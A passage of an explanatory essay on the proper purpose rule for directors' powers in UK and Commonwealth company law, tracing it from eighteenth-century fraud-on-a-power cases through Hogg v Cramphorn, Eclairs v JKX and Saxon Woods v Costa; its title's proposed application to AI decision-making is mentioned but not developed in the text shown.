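# The proper purpose rule for directors' powers in UK and Commonwealth company law, and its use as a test of decisions made by AI systems

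## Why directors' powers are limited by purpose

Under the proper purpose rule, which applies in the United Kingdom and other Commonwealth countries, company directors may use each of their powers only for the purposes for which they hold it. A court may set aside a decision made for an improper purpose, even if the wording of the power covers the decision and the directors acted honestly and for what they believed to be the company's good. English judges developed the rule in eighteenth-century disputes over family land, before modern company law existed. Because the rule separates what a decision-maker may do from the purposes they may do it for, it could also serve as a test for AI systems that make decisions in a company's name.

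Directors can break the proper purpose rule even when they mean well, as *Hogg v Cramphorn Ltd* shows. On 29 March 1963 a bidder offered to buy all the issued shares of Cramphorn Ltd. The directors believed that the company would do better if he did not get control and, according to the case's headnote, they acted in good faith. In April they had the company set up a trust to hold shares for the benefit of its employees, and they agreed to issue the trustees 5,707 preference shares carrying ten votes each on a poll (a vote counted by shares, not by heads). This placed some 57,000 votes with trustees on whom the directors could rely. Mr Justice Buckley held that directors could not properly issue shares to defeat an unwelcome bid, even if they sincerely thought the company was better off under their own management. A court can undo a share issue made for that purpose unless the shareholders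 have approved it afterwards.

### The board, the general meeting and the articles

A company is a legal person, separate from the people who put money into it. It owns its own property and owes its own debts, but it has to act through human beings, whom company law groups into two bodies. The board of directors runs the business. The shareholders decide a shorter list of questions by vote at a general meeting, usually with one vote for each share. For example, in *Eclairs Group Ltd v JKX Oil & Gas plc* (2015), the UK Supreme Court set out the agenda of an oil company's 2013 annual meeting. The shareholders were to vote on the re-election of the chief executive, the directors' pay report, and whether the board could issue shares for cash, do so without first offering them to existing shareholders, and buy the company's own shares in the market.

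Shareholders can elect or remove directors by ordinary resolution, which requires a simple majority. More important matters require a special resolution, which needs at least 75% of the votes, so anyone with more than 25% can block it.

The articles, the company's internal constitution, divide power between the shareholders and the board. They are a contract between the company and its shareholders, and among the shareholders themselves, as the Privy Council explained in *Tianrui (International) Holding Company Ltd v China Shanshui Cement Group Ltd* (2024). The Privy Council, which sits in London, is the final court of appeal for a number of Commonwealth countries and British territories. The shareholders can change the articles by special resolution. Until they do, the board has the powers that the articles give it, often in very broad terms. In *Howard Smith v Ampol* (1974), the leading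 modern case on the rule, the articles let the directors allot shares to whomever they chose, on whatever terms and at whatever time they thought fit, without indicating what the power was for.

An allotment is the board's act of issuing new shares to a chosen person. It brings in money, and it also changes everyone else's share of the votes. Someone who holds 51 of a company's 100 shares can carry any ordinary resolution alone. If the board allots 30 new shares to a friend, the same 51 shares are 39% of the total and the majority has gone, although nobody has taken a single share away from their owner. The loss of a blocking minority can matter just as much. In the dispute that reached the Privy Council in 2024, a cement producer called Tianrui held 28.16% of a rival. It alleged that the rival's board had issued shares so as to bring that holding below 25%, and in the event it fell to 21.85%,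 too little to block a special resolution. Tianrui complained that other shareholders could now push through a merger that it had no means of stopping. (The appeal turned on assumed facts, and the company had an innocent explanation: it needed more shares in public hands to keep its stock exchange listing.)

Directors manage a company's property, but the company owns it. A trustee, by contrast, holds legal title to the trust property and must use it for the beneficiaries. Directors instead hold powers, which they must use for the company's benefit and not their own. Lawyers call a person in this position a fiduciary, and a power held on these terms a fiduciary power. Lord Sumption said in the UK Supreme Court that the law has always treated a director as a trustee of his powers, even though he has no title to the company's assets. A director owes this duty to the company, not to each shareholder.

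### Fraud on a power

The comparison with trustees goes back to the rule's origins. An eighteenth-century landowner who wanted to keep an estate in the family would often leave it to one relative for life (the life tenant) and then to another. He would also give the life tenant certain powers over the estate, commonly including the power to grant a jointure, an income from the land for the life tenant's wife if she outlived him. The next heir bore this charge on his inheritance so that the widow had something to live on. A life tenant in debt might be tempted to misuse the power.

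In *Lane v Page* (1754) a husband granted his wife a jointure under an agreement that his creditor should have part of it. The court set the grant aside so far as it benefited the creditor. The wife confirmed the arrangement after her husband's death, but she could not waive the wrong it had done to the next heir.

Four years later the High Court of Chancery decided *Aleyn v Belchier* (1758) on similar facts. Thomas Aleyn had left an estate worth £540 a year. After his widow's death it was to go to his nephew Edmund for life and, if Edmund left no sons, to Thomas's brother Giles. Edmund had a power to make a jointure on any woman he married. He came to owe William Belchier £1,760. In 1750 he married a woman with no fortune and soon used the power in her favour, under an agreement that she would keep only part of the income, as an annuity, and the rest would go towards his debts. Giles sued.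 The court called the transaction a fraud upon the power and set it aside, apart from the wife's annuity, which Giles had offered to pay. Lawyers still cite the case for the principle that a person with a power must use it in good faith "for the end designed". Lord Northington, who decided the case, thought that no point was better established, so the doctrine was evidently not new even then.

The deed appeared valid, because the will allowed Edmund to settle a jointure on his wife and he had done so. England then had separate courts of common law and equity, and the Court of Chancery, the court of equity, could grant relief where the strict legal position seemed unconscionable. Lord St Leonards's 1861 treatise on powers explained how the courts divided the work, in a passage that Lord Sales discussed in *Fraud on a Power* (2019), a lecture he gave as a justice of the Supreme Court. If a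 power allows its holder to give property to A, B or C and he gives it to Z, the mistake is plain from the document, and a common law court could deal with it. Chancery dealt with cases that a common law court could not, in which the holder had followed the terms exactly but had made a private bargain behind them.

A bargain could invalidate the use of a power even if the holder made no money from it. In *Duke of Portland v Topham* (1864), whose facts Sales also sets out, the holder of a power could give a fund to either or both of two sisters. He gave all of it to one of them by deed, but under a side arrangement she would have only half for her own use. The other half would be invested in the names of the holder, the sister and her brother, for them to distribute later as they saw fit. The House of Lords set the gift aside. Lord Westbury said that the holder must act with "an entire and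 single view" to the power's real purpose and must not use it for any "sinister" object, by which he meant only an object beyond the purpose and intent of the power.

In *Vatcher v Paull* (1915), Lord Parker said in the Privy Council that fraud on a power need not involve fraud in the ordinary legal sense, or any conduct that could properly be called dishonest or immoral. It means only that the holder has used the power for a purpose, or with an intention, that the document creating it does not justify. The term "fraud on a power" continued to mislead people, and in *Grand View Private Trust Co Ltd and another v Wen-Young Wong* (2022) the Privy Council suggested that lawyers drop it and speak of the proper purpose rule. The court repeated that a trustee can break the rule while acting in good faith and with a real wish to benefit the beneficiaries.

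### The rule reaches company directors

By the time of *Duke of Portland v Topham* the courts were already applying the same idea to boards. In *Fraser v Whalley*, decided in February 1864, the shareholders of a railway company were about to vote on whether to remove the directors, and the directors proposed to issue new shares so that the vote would fail. They relied on an old resolution that had authorised a share issue for a particular purpose. The court stopped them on two grounds. First, that purpose was no longer available, so the directors could not use the authority as if it were a general one. Second, even if they had the power, they could not issue shares expressly to create votes for a coming general meeting.

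The directors also had a procedural defence under the rule in *Foss v Harbottle*, which is that courts leave a company's internal management to the company. The court in *Fraser v Whalley* answered that this was not a question of internal management, because the directors were trying to prevent the shareholders from legitimately carrying on that management. This argument goes further than anything in the jointure cases, since the railway directors were trying to decide a vote, whereas Edmund Aleyn had diverted money.

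*Cannon v Trask* (1875) extended the point to a power unrelated to shares, the directors' power to fix the time of the company's general meeting. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, Sir James Bacon held that it was improper for directors to choose a time when they knew hostile shareholders could not attend. In *Anglo-Universal Bank v Baragnon* (1881), Sir George Jessel took the same view of the board's power to make calls (demands for money still unpaid on shares). He said that a call would be improper if its object was to disqualify hostile shareholders from voting. Nobody had proved such an object in that case, so his remark is weaker authority than the other two decisions.

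Most of the later disputes were about share issues. The Privy Council reviewed the authorities in 2024. Wilberforce Chambers, a set of London barristers, lists them as including *Fraser v Whalley*, *Punt v Symons & Co Ltd* (1903), *Hogg v Cramphorn*, *Howard Smith v Ampol* and later cases, with both English and Australian decisions among them.

Not everyone accepts that these authorities establish a separate rule about purpose. Ernest Lim, a company lawyer at the University of Hong Kong, has argued that in *Howard Smith*, *Hogg* and two other modern cases the judges used the language of proper purpose but struck down the directors' decisions mainly because they breached an implied term in the company's constitution. *Tianrui* gives this reading some support. The Privy Council held there that a diluted shareholder can sue because the articles contain an implied term about how directors will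 use the power to allot shares. But that term requires directors to act in accordance with their fiduciary duty and for the purpose for which they received the power, so the shareholder's contractual claim still depends on the older duty. Lim's argument therefore seems stronger as an account of who can sue than as a reason to doubt that the rule exists.

### The Companies Act 2006

Until 2006, British directors' general duties were found in case law. The Law Commission for England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission recommended a statutory statement of these duties, and Parliament enacted one in the *Companies Act 2006*. According to the Act's official notes, the statement is a code of conduct that sets out how directors should behave without telling them explicitly what to do.

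Section 171 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires a director to (a) act in accordance with the company's constitution and (b) "only exercise powers for the ...". Paragraph (b) is the proper purpose rule. Parliament did not list the purposes of any power, and could hardly have done so, because the powers themselves differ from one company's articles to the next. According to the Act's explanatory notes, the purpose of a power depends on the context of each situation. The word "only" has caused difficulty where a board had several purposes at once.

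Section 170 links section 171(b) to the older case law. Subsection (3) says that the general duties in the Act are based on the old common law rules and equitable principles, and replace them as the source of what a director owes to the company. A company that complains of an improper allotment today therefore relies on section 171(b), not on *Fraser v Whalley*. But subsection (4) requires judges to interpret and apply the statutory duties in the same way as the old rules, and to have regard to the corresponding rules and principles. Judges therefore still look to *Fraser v Whalley* and the trust cases, including new ones, to interpret section 171(b). If they refine the rule in a dispute over a family settlement, their reasoning can bear on directors too, without any amendment to the Act.

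### Two reasons for the rule

The first reason for the rule applies to every fiduciary. As Sales points out, people who draft documents meant to last for decades cannot foresee what will happen, so they may give somebody a discretion. The discretion must be wide to be useful, but wide wording leaves room for the holder to serve his own ends, as Edmund Aleyn did. Limiting the power by purpose lets the drafter keep the wide wording without authorising every use it would permit. Lord Sumption called the rule one of the main means by which equity enforces the proper conduct of directors.

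This does not account so well for the directors of Cramphorn, who diverted nothing and believed they were protecting the company. The other reason fits them better, and it comes from how a company's constitution divides decisions. The articles leave some questions to the shareholders, including who sits on the board. Directors who create votes, or time a meeting to keep voters away, are answering such a question themselves. Their sincerity is no defence, because the shareholders are entitled to decide the question even if the board would decide it well. Nor is it a defence that the shareholders were about to vote selfishly. Directors owe loyalty to the company, but shareholders owe none to the company or its board, as Lord Sumption observed in the UK Supreme Court, and within broad limits they may vote in their own interest and oppose management for good reasons or bad. A board that thinks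 them mistaken may argue with them before the vote.

In most of the company cases both reasons apply, but the first can apply without the second. Directors who used a power to borrow in order to prop up a friend's failing business would misuse the power without affecting any shareholder's vote. Lord Justice Briggs thought the courts had special cause to be strict where votes are at stake, even with well-meaning boards. When *Eclairs* was before the Court of Appeal, he wrote that directors who are anxious to protect their company from something shareholders propose may find the temptation to interfere "very hard to resist" unless the courts make the consequences clear and keep to them.

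## Scope, good faith and purpose as separate limits

The directors of Cramphorn acted honestly and still lost, because honesty is only one of the things a court looks for. A board's decision has to pass three tests, all of them in the *Companies Act 2006*:

1. Did the words of the power allow the decision? A board that goes beyond a power in the articles breaches section 171(a), the duty to follow the company's constitution.
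2. Did the directors act in good faith for the company's success? Under section 172(1) a director must do what he believes, in good faith, will best promote that success for the benefit of the shareholders as a whole. He must also have regard to matters such as long-term consequences, the interests of employees and fairness between shareholders.
3. Did the directors use the power for the purpose for which they hold it? This is the proper purpose rule in section 171(b).

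### One company, three bad decisions

Suppose a bakery company called Tarn has 1,000 shares, of which Ms Reed owns 510. Its articles let the board issue up to 200 new shares a year, to anyone and on any terms. Suppose also that a court would find that the power's purpose is to raise money for the business. Tarn's board could fail any one of the tests of scope, good faith and purpose and still pass the other two.

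A share issue could fail on scope alone. The directors may issue up to 200 shares, but they issue 250 to pay for a second bakery, which they believe will be profitable. They offer the shares to all the shareholders in proportion to their existing holdings. The issue exceeds the directors' power even though they are sincere and are raising money for the business.

The share issue could fail on good faith. The directors issue 200 shares to pay for the second bakery, and they spend the money on it. Privately, each has come to think that the bakery will lose money and that Tarn would do better without it, but they announced it last year and nobody wants to be the first to back out. They have kept to the limit and raised money for the business, but for a plan they do not believe is good for the company.

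The share issue could instead fail because of its purpose. Tarn does not need money. The directors sincerely believe, perhaps rightly, that Ms Reed is about to install a managing director who will ruin the business. They issue 200 shares to a friendly supplier, which cuts her holding from 51% to 42.5%, so that she can no longer pass an ordinary resolution alone. The articles allow an issue of that size, and the directors are trying to protect the company, but they have used a power meant for raising money to decide who controls the company.

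A case that fails only on good faith is the hardest of these to construct. Directors who do not believe in a decision usually have some other reason for making it, such as a commission or a favour to a relative, and a court would probably call that reason an improper purpose as well. By contrast, the courts have dealt with real cases of honest boards acting for an improper purpose.

In *Eclairs Group Ltd v JKX Oil & Gas plc* (2015), the articles of JKX, an oil company, let the board suspend a shareholder's votes if it had reasonable cause to believe that he had given false answers to a formal notice asking who had an interest in his shares. Six days before the 2013 annual meeting, the board suspended the votes on two holdings that together made up 39% of the company. The trial judge found that the directors had reasonable cause to believe the answers were false, so they had met the conditions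 in the articles. Nobody challenged their good faith, and he thought nobody could. But he also found that most of the directors who took part in the decision had wanted to stop these shareholders voting against the board's resolutions, whereas the purpose of the power was to make people give the information. He therefore set the suspension aside. The Court of Appeal disagreed, but the Supreme Court restored the result.

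### Excess of power and abuse of power

When Tarn's board issues 250 shares under a power to issue 200, it commits an excess of power because the words of the power do not permit the act. When it issues 200 shares to weaken Ms Reed's vote, the words permit the act, but the board commits an abuse of power because it uses the power for a purpose for which it was not given. Lord Sumption drew this distinction in *Eclairs* and said that the proper purpose rule deals only with abuse.

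A court decides whether there was an excess of power by interpreting the articles, including anything they imply, and comparing them with what the board did. The directors' reasons don't matter to that question, but the court has to know them to decide whether there was an abuse. Lord Sumption quoted Viscount Finlay's statement in *Hindle v John Cotton Ltd* (1919) that where the question is one of abuse, the directors' state of mind and motive are "all important".

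Careful drafting therefore protects a board much better against a charge of excess than against a charge of abuse. If Tarn's shareholders changed the articles to allow 2,000 new shares a year, the issue of 250 shares for the second bakery would be within the board's power, but the change would not make the issue to the friendly supplier any more proper.

### Why an honest belief is not enough

The classic statement on good faith comes from *Re Smith and Fawcett Ltd* (1942). The company's articles gave the directors an "absolute and uncontrolled discretion" to refuse to register share transfers, and the question was whether anybody could challenge a refusal. Lord Greene, the Master of the Rolls, said that directors must use such a discretion in good faith in what they, not the court, consider the company's interests, "and not for any collateral purpose".

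Most of that sentence protects directors from judges who think they could run the business better. Its last six words limit that protection, even for directors with an "absolute" discretion. Lee (2014), who traced the purpose duty through several Commonwealth countries, writes that Lord Greene's statement started a debate. The closing words might only explain what good faith means, since a director with a private aim is not trying to serve the company. Or they might add a second condition, which a director could break while trying his best to serve the company.

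English courts have treated proper purpose as a second condition, in addition to good faith. Hans Tjio, in *The Proper Purpose Rule*, a commentary on *Eclairs*, reads the Supreme Court as confirming that the purpose rule and the duty of good faith make different demands on directors. Mr Justice Harman had made the point more bluntly in *Re a Company, ex parte Glossop* (1988), a dispute over unpaid dividends. He said that boards cannot justify their actions simply "by invoking the incantation" that they decided in good faith and in the company's interests. He took *Howard Smith v Ampol* to establish that a court can overturn a decision even if the directors were not seeking personal gain and honestly believed that it was best for the company.

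Harman also gave a hypothetical example about dividends, rather than takeovers or votes for directors. The shareholders in general meeting could not declare a larger dividend than the board recommended. Suppose the directors recommend a low dividend because they want to keep the money to build a bigger company, without regard to the shareholders' right to have profits paid out as far as is commercially possible. Harman thought a court could hear a challenge to that decision, even if the directors sincerely believed in the benefits of growth. The example does not cover directors who considered the shareholders' claim to the profits and then decided that the business needed the money.

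### The four steps in *Extrasure*

Jonathan Crow, a barrister sitting as a deputy judge, set out a method for applying the purpose rule in *Extrasure Travel Insurances Ltd v Scattergood*, a Chancery Division case of 2002. The court should:

1. identify the power that the directors used;
2. identify the proper purpose for which they hold it;
3. identify the substantial purpose for which they in fact used it; and
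4. decide whether that purpose was proper.

All of this was already in one long sentence of Lord Wilberforce's in *Howard Smith v Ampol*. A court, he said, should ascertain the nature of the power and the limits within which directors may use it, then examine the substantial purpose for which they used it, and then decide whether that purpose was proper. Later judges have cited the two cases together. (*Extrasure* is also one of the cases that Lim puts down mainly to implied terms.)

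The issue of shares to Tarn's friendly supplier illustrates the method. The court first identifies the power used, which is the power to issue shares. This step matters because if the court treated the issue as part of the board's general power to manage the business, the purpose of the power would be as wide as the business itself, and almost any sincere decision would pass. On the facts supposed, the purpose of the power to issue shares is to raise money. The board's substantial purpose was to take away Ms Reed's majority. It was also the board's only purpose, because Tarn needed no money; the word "substantial" becomes important when a board has several. Taking away a majority does not raise money, so the purpose was improper. The court does not have to decide whether Ms Reed's managing director would have ruined the company.

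The proper purpose test is partly subjective and partly objective. Lord Sumption called it "necessarily subjective", while counsel in litigation over the collapse of the retailer BHS relied on *Extrasure* to argue that it is objective. The subjective part concerns what the directors were actually trying to achieve. The court then decides what the power is for and whether their aim falls within it, so directors can be wrong even when they sincerely believe their purpose is proper.

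### A sincere director who misled his board

In July 2026 the Supreme Court had to decide whether sincerity was enough to satisfy section 172. *Saxon Woods Investments Ltd v Costa* (2026) concerned Spring Media, the holding company of a group that provides creative services to fashion, beauty and luxury brands. Mark Loy co-founded the business in 1996 and needed outside money in 2012 to expand into New York. Francesco Costa invested, joined the board and became its chairman. He owned no shares directly but, according to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, had a substantial indirect interest through a Luxembourg entity. Saxon Woods, which later sued him, held 22.33% of the company for a trust that Loy had set up.

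In May 2016 the company and its shareholders signed an agreement to work together in good faith towards an "Exit", meaning a sale of the company or its business, by 31 December 2019. If no sale had taken place by then, the board was to engage an investment bank to bring one about. The board left the sale entirely to Costa.

Costa believed that a later sale would fetch a much better price. In the trial judge's words, a firm offer of $100m in late 2019 that the shareholders could accept would have been "almost the worst possible outcome" from his point of view. He therefore hid the sale process from all but one of the other directors, and aggressively rebuffed them when they tried to find out more. He gave the board the impression that the company was keeping to the agreement when he knew that it was not. He did not tell the board that his instructions to the company's bankers and lawyers did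 not cover a sale in 2019. He also used delaying tactics, and 2019 ended without a sale, as he had intended. The Covid pandemic then ended the prospect of a good sale.

Saxon Woods brought an unfair prejudice petition, a remedy for shareholders harmed by unfair conduct of a company's affairs. It asked the court to order Costa to buy its shares at the price they would have had if the company had carried out the agreed strategy. All three courts that heard the case found against Costa, but they differed on whether he had broken his duty of good faith.

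The trial judge, Simon Gleeson, found that Saxon Woods had suffered unfair prejudice but that Costa had not breached section 172. He thought Costa sincerely believed he was acting in the best interests of the company and its investors, and summed up Costa's attitude to them as "they will thank me in the long run". Under his order, Costa had to buy the shares only if Saxon Woods proved at a later hearing that, had the company kept to the agreement, it would have received a final offer of more than US$75m, net of debt, by the end of 2019.

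In 2025 the Court of Appeal held that Costa had breached section 172, and removed the condition. First, he had not acted in good faith, because he had deceived the board, which was dishonest by the objective standard that English courts use elsewhere in the law. Second, the shareholders' agreement had already defined success for the company, so he was not free to substitute his own strategy.

Costa appealed to the Supreme Court, represented by Jonathan Crow, who had been the deputy judge in *Extrasure*. Crow's argument began with the wording of section 172, which requires a director to act in the way that "he considers, in good faith," will promote the company's success. On this reading, good faith governs only what the director thinks, so a director who honestly believes that a course is best for the company may pursue it by any means, including misleading his colleagues, without breaching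 section 172.

The court dismissed the appeal unanimously. Lord Briggs, who gave the judgment, accepted that strict grammar might favour Costa, but held that a director must act in good faith as well as think in good faith. He relied partly on history, because section 170 ties the statutory duties to the older law. Lawyers had long called the test in *Smith and Fawcett* subjective, but in his view they meant only that a court would not replace the directors' genuine view of the company's interests with its own. *Smith and Fawcett* was about what a board could do, and Lord Briggs could find no decision or academic writing before 2006 that gave the same freedom to one director secretly working against a strategy his board had adopted. Judges had looked at conduct as well as belief. In 1878 Sir George Jessel had refused to "dive into the recesses of his mind" to see whether a director who misapplied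 the company's money had persuaded himself that this was honest.

Lord Briggs also considered the section's place in the Act. The general duties are meant to support the way a company governs itself under its constitution, which normally means management by the whole board, by majority if its members disagree. Costa's reading would let one director secretly defeat that arrangement, and perhaps even oblige him to. Lord Briggs called this "a recipe for chaos and paralysis in corporate governance" and could not believe that the Act's drafters had intended it.

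The papers that led to the Act gave Costa's argument some support. In 2000 the reviewers of company law considered adding an express duty of honesty but decided against it because they thought its effects would be hard to predict. Lord Briggs found that the papers supported both sides and that nobody had considered a director who conceals his own strategy from the board. His answer seems fair, because the reviewers worried that a vague duty of honesty might stop directors doing things that were good for the company, such as ending a contract, and nothing in the judgment prevents a board from openly deciding to do that.

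The Supreme Court therefore rejected a purely subjective reading of section 172 without allowing judges to second-guess business decisions. The court will start by accepting a director's genuine belief about what is best for the company, but it will judge for itself whether he acted on that belief loyally. Costa's fellow directors were "the human manifestation of the Company", so by hiding his plan from them he hid it from the company. Lord Briggs thought this was enough to show bad faith without the Court of Appeal's separate test of dishonesty, though dishonesty could be evidence of disloyalty.

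He did not decide whether the Court of Appeal's other reason was correct, namely that the shareholders' agreement had settled what success meant. Circumstances can change after a company signs a contract, and its directors may then need to consider whether to change course, even if that means breaking the contract. But the board would have to make that decision, and Costa could not make it alone and in secret.

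### What the decision leaves for the purpose rule

Lord Briggs said that Costa's conduct could also be described as a plain breach of both limbs of section 171. Costa had undermined the constitution, which gave management to the board. The board had also given him authority over the sale to carry out the agreed strategy, but he used it to pursue the opposite one. Lord Briggs did not go through the four steps in *Extrasure*, but they fit the facts easily. Applying them also shows that the purpose rule can apply to powers the board delegates to one director, as well as to powers the articles give the board.

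These remarks were not necessary to the result, which depended on section 172. The law firm TLT takes the judgment to mean that a director who uses delegated authority for an inconsistent strategy breaches both sections. In its press summary, however, the court says only that Costa's conduct "might have been characterised" as a breach of section 171.

The purpose rule now matters less in a case against a director like Costa, because a claimant can rely on section 172 alone. Lord Briggs said it is no defence that the complaint looks more like a breach of another general duty. A commentary on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) describes the breach of section 172 as excluding and misleading the board and using delegated authority to undermine its strategy. The last of these is in substance an abuse of power. Section 172 also covers conduct that the purpose rule does not, because misleading colleagues is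 disloyal even when it involves no use of a power. A director who acts openly may still breach the duty, since Lord Briggs spoke of a duty not to subvert the board's management "covertly or otherwise".

The position is different when the whole board acts together. The directors of Tarn who issued shares to the friendly supplier hid nothing from one another. They followed the articles and made a collective decision they believed was good for the company. The Supreme Court's holdings about Costa do not clearly put them in breach of section 172, but they still breached section 171(b). *Eclairs* followed the same pattern, and Lord Briggs cited it with approval as a case where genuine belief in the company's best interests was not a sufficient defence.

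A later court might extend his reasoning. If section 172 stops a disloyal director from interfering with the board's right to manage the company, it could also stop a disloyal board from interfering with the shareholders' right to choose the directors. But to do so, the court would have to determine which decisions the constitution had left to the shareholders and whether the board had used its powers to make one of them, so it would still be applying a purpose test, only under section 172.

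### Should good faith be enough?

In *Eclairs*, the majority in the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Longmore and Sir Robin Jacob, thought that the purpose rule was an unnecessary restriction on an honest board. They said that it had no significant place in the operation of JKX's power to suspend votes. The articles allowed the directors to suspend a shareholder's votes once they reasonably believed that he had not answered properly, and neither the articles nor the Act stated any further limit. The shareholder could avoid suspension by telling the truth. Directors fighting off predators would naturally want to stop them voting, and the judges doubted that whoever drafted the articles had wanted a detailed investigation of directors' minds in a fast-moving dispute. In Canada, the court in *Teck Corporation v Millar* (1972) also gave more weight to directors' honest and reasonable beliefs when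 it considered a board's resistance to a takeover.

A broader argument against a separate purpose limit is that directors know more about the business than judges do, which is why Lord Greene told judges to respect directors' view of the company's interests. If a board has kept to the articles and honestly done its best for the company, it seems strange to set its decision aside because of an unwritten limit.

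The reply is that good faith does not determine who was entitled to make the decision. A board can sincerely take a decision that belongs to the shareholders, as Cramphorn's did. Costa wanted a better price for the investors, but the decision whether to wait for it belonged to his whole board. Lord Sumption made a related point about *Hogg v Cramphorn*, saying that the company's interest was "an additional and not an alternative test". Harman's dividend example also fits, because the board's low recommendation prevents the shareholders from voting for more.

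The reply works less well when nobody else has a claim to the decision, as when directors borrow in the company's name to help a friend. But a court could often find such directors in breach of section 172, because they were not trying to help the company.

A test of good faith alone would also require courts to examine directors' minds, because they would have to decide whether the directors' belief was genuine. The complaint about unwritten limits is harder to answer. Tarn's directors can easily check the limit of 200, but they can observe a limit of purpose only if they can work out what their power to issue shares is for, and the articles do not state a purpose.

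## How a court decides what a power is for

A company's articles rarely state the purpose of the powers they give the board. Lord Sumption noted in *Eclairs Group Ltd v JKX Oil & Gas plc* (2015) that none of the powers in the leading cases had a stated purpose, so the courts had to infer one. He explained that a court looks for the "mischief" of the provision, meaning the problem its drafters wanted to solve. The court infers this from the provision's express terms, their effect, and the court's understanding of the business context.

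*Eclairs* shows how the method works and how much judges can disagree about the result. The power had detailed conditions attached, so the judges had plenty of text to reason from, but two of the three judges in the Court of Appeal still thought the board could use it to win a vote.

### The fight over JKX

JKX Oil & Gas, an English company listed on the London Stock Exchange, had oil and gas reserves mainly in Russia and Ukraine. By 2013 its share price was very low and two British Virgin Islands companies held large stakes. Eclairs, linked to the Ukrainian businessmen Igor Kolomoisky and Gennadiy Bogolyubov, owned 27.55%, and Glengary, which Alexander Zhukov controlled, owned 11.45%. JKX's directors believed they were facing a corporate raid, by which the judges meant an attempt to use a minority stake to get control of a company without paying the other shareholders a proper price. Both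 sides accepted at trial that Kolomoisky and Bogolyubov had a reputation as raiders, but the judge did not decide whether they deserved it.

Eclairs could block any special resolution. JKX had been trying to raise capital by issuing new shares, but its proposals needed special resolutions and Kolomoisky's opposition had defeated them. In March 2013 Eclairs called for a shareholders' meeting to remove the chief executive and the commercial director and appoint three new directors. JKX rejected the request on technical grounds and started sending disclosure notices.

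Section 793 of the *Companies Act 2006* allows a public company to send a disclosure notice to anyone it reasonably believes to have an interest in its shares. The notice can require the recipient to describe that interest and reveal any agreement about how the votes will be used. JKX wanted to know whether Eclairs and Glengary were acting together. Everyone who replied in March denied having such an arrangement.

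The annual meeting was due on 5 June. In the Court of Appeal's decision in the case, *JKX Oil & Gas Plc & Ors v Eclairs Group Ltd* (2014), Lord Justice Briggs quoted an email the chairman sent to his fellow directors on 9 May. It described efforts to "carry the day" at the meeting, including lobbying shareholders, possibly issuing new shares, and looking for any way the Eclairs and Glengary votes might be invalid. Four days later the company sent a second round of disclosure notices, with replies due by 28 May. On 23 May Eclairs publicly urged shareholders to vote against five of the board's resolutions, two of them special resolutions. The replies to the notices arrived on 27 and 28 May and again denied any agreement, although Glengary admitted some discussions with Eclairs about JKX's performance.

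When the board met on 30 May, the two directors whom Eclairs had wanted to remove stood aside. The other seven concluded that the replies were false or incomplete, and the next day the company issued restriction notices that stopped Eclairs and Glengary from voting or transferring their shares.

Eclairs and Glengary went to court on 4 June. The meeting was a day away, so a judge let them vote provisionally and left a later trial to decide whether the votes counted. The ordinary resolutions passed despite their opposition, but the special resolutions would pass only if the suspension was valid. Mr Justice Mann set the restriction notices aside on 30 August 2013 in *Eclairs Group Ltd and Another v JKX Oil and Gas Plc*. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision by two to one in May 2014, and the Supreme Court restored it in December 2015. All five justices agreed on what the power was for, but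 not on how to treat a board with several purposes. Shareholders then removed most of JKX's directors, as Langford and Ramsay note in their commentary on the decision, *The Proper Purpose Rule as a Constraint on Directors' Autonomy*.

### What article 42 was for

The board had acted under article 42 of JKX's articles. The Act already let a company ask a court to restrict the shares of someone who had not answered a disclosure notice. Article 42 let the board impose restrictions itself if the information had not arrived within 14 days, or if the board knew or had reasonable cause to believe that the information was false or materially incorrect. The board could bar the shareholder from voting, block transfers of his shares and withhold his dividends. The restrictions ended automatically seven days after the company received the proper information, and any withheld dividends became payable.

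These terms all concern information. The board could restrict shares only after someone had failed to answer the company's questions properly, and it had to lift the restrictions once he had answered. Lord Sumption concluded that the power existed only to support the company's statutory right to ask those questions. Earlier cases on the court's own power to restrict shares gave this conclusion some support. In *Re Ricardo Group plc* (1989), Mr Justice Millett had said that restrictions were a sanction to compel people to supply information, and were no longer justified once it had been supplied. He had also said that they were not "weapons to gain a temporary advantage over an opponent" in a contested takeover.

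Lord Sumption found three related purposes in article 42:

- **Inducing disclosure.** A shareholder who cannot vote, sell or collect dividends has a reason to answer. Lord Sumption thought this was the least that the drafters could have intended. But if it were the only purpose, the board would be powerless against a shareholder so stubborn that no restriction would ever make him answer.
- **Protecting the other shareholders from deciding in ignorance.** People who vote on a company's future should know who else is voting and who is allied with whom. Lord Sumption quoted an earlier judge's remark that a company can insist on contests for shareholders' support taking place "with cards on the table".
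- **Punishing the default.** Someone who ignores the obligations that come with an interest in shares should not enjoy the benefits. Lord Sumption inferred this from the range of sanctions, because withholding a dividend does nothing to inform other voters.

Lord Sumption accepted that suspending 39% of the votes might affect the result of a close resolution, but he called this a consequence of the restrictions and no part of their proper purpose. The article provided a remedy for missing information, and the result of the vote had no bearing on whether information was missing.

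Briggs illustrated the distinction with an example. Suppose shareholders are about to vote without knowing that two large investors have a pact. The board may suspend the investors' votes so that the other shareholders are not disadvantaged by their ignorance. Now suppose the board wants to pass a special resolution, and one investor has enough votes to block it however much the other shareholders know. Suspending his votes would remove his veto without correcting any disadvantage caused by ignorance. Two of the resolutions at JKX's meeting were of this kind, since Eclairs alone could defeat them.

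The distinction is still a fine one. A board may legitimately take away a shareholder's votes to press him to answer or to punish him for not answering, so two boards could issue identical notices for different purposes and only one of them would be acting properly. Lord Sumption conceded that the line might be difficult to draw in practice, but thought it clear in principle.

The judges who agreed about the result described the purpose somewhat differently. Mann spoke of a "sanction or an incentive" to put the default right. Briggs added the protection of other shareholders. He relied partly on the Act, under which a court normally may not lift its own restrictions, even after disclosure, if anyone has gained an unfair advantage from the earlier silence. Lord Sumption reached a similar protective purpose without the Act, because he thought its scheme and the one in the company's articles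 differed too much for the wording of one to explain the other. These differences did not matter in *Eclairs*, because none of the judges who found that the power was limited by its purpose included winning a vote in that purpose. They could matter a good deal if a board had given up hope of an answer and only wanted to punish the shareholder, since it would be safer under Lord Sumption's description than under Millett's.

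### The case for leaving the rule out

The majority in the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Longmore and Sir Robin Jacob, would not have applied the rule to article 42, mainly because a shareholder could keep his vote by telling the truth. By contrast, a shareholder can do nothing when a board issues new shares to dilute him because he opposes it, as in *Hogg v Cramphorn*. The majority described a shareholder who answers falsely as the victim of his own choice.

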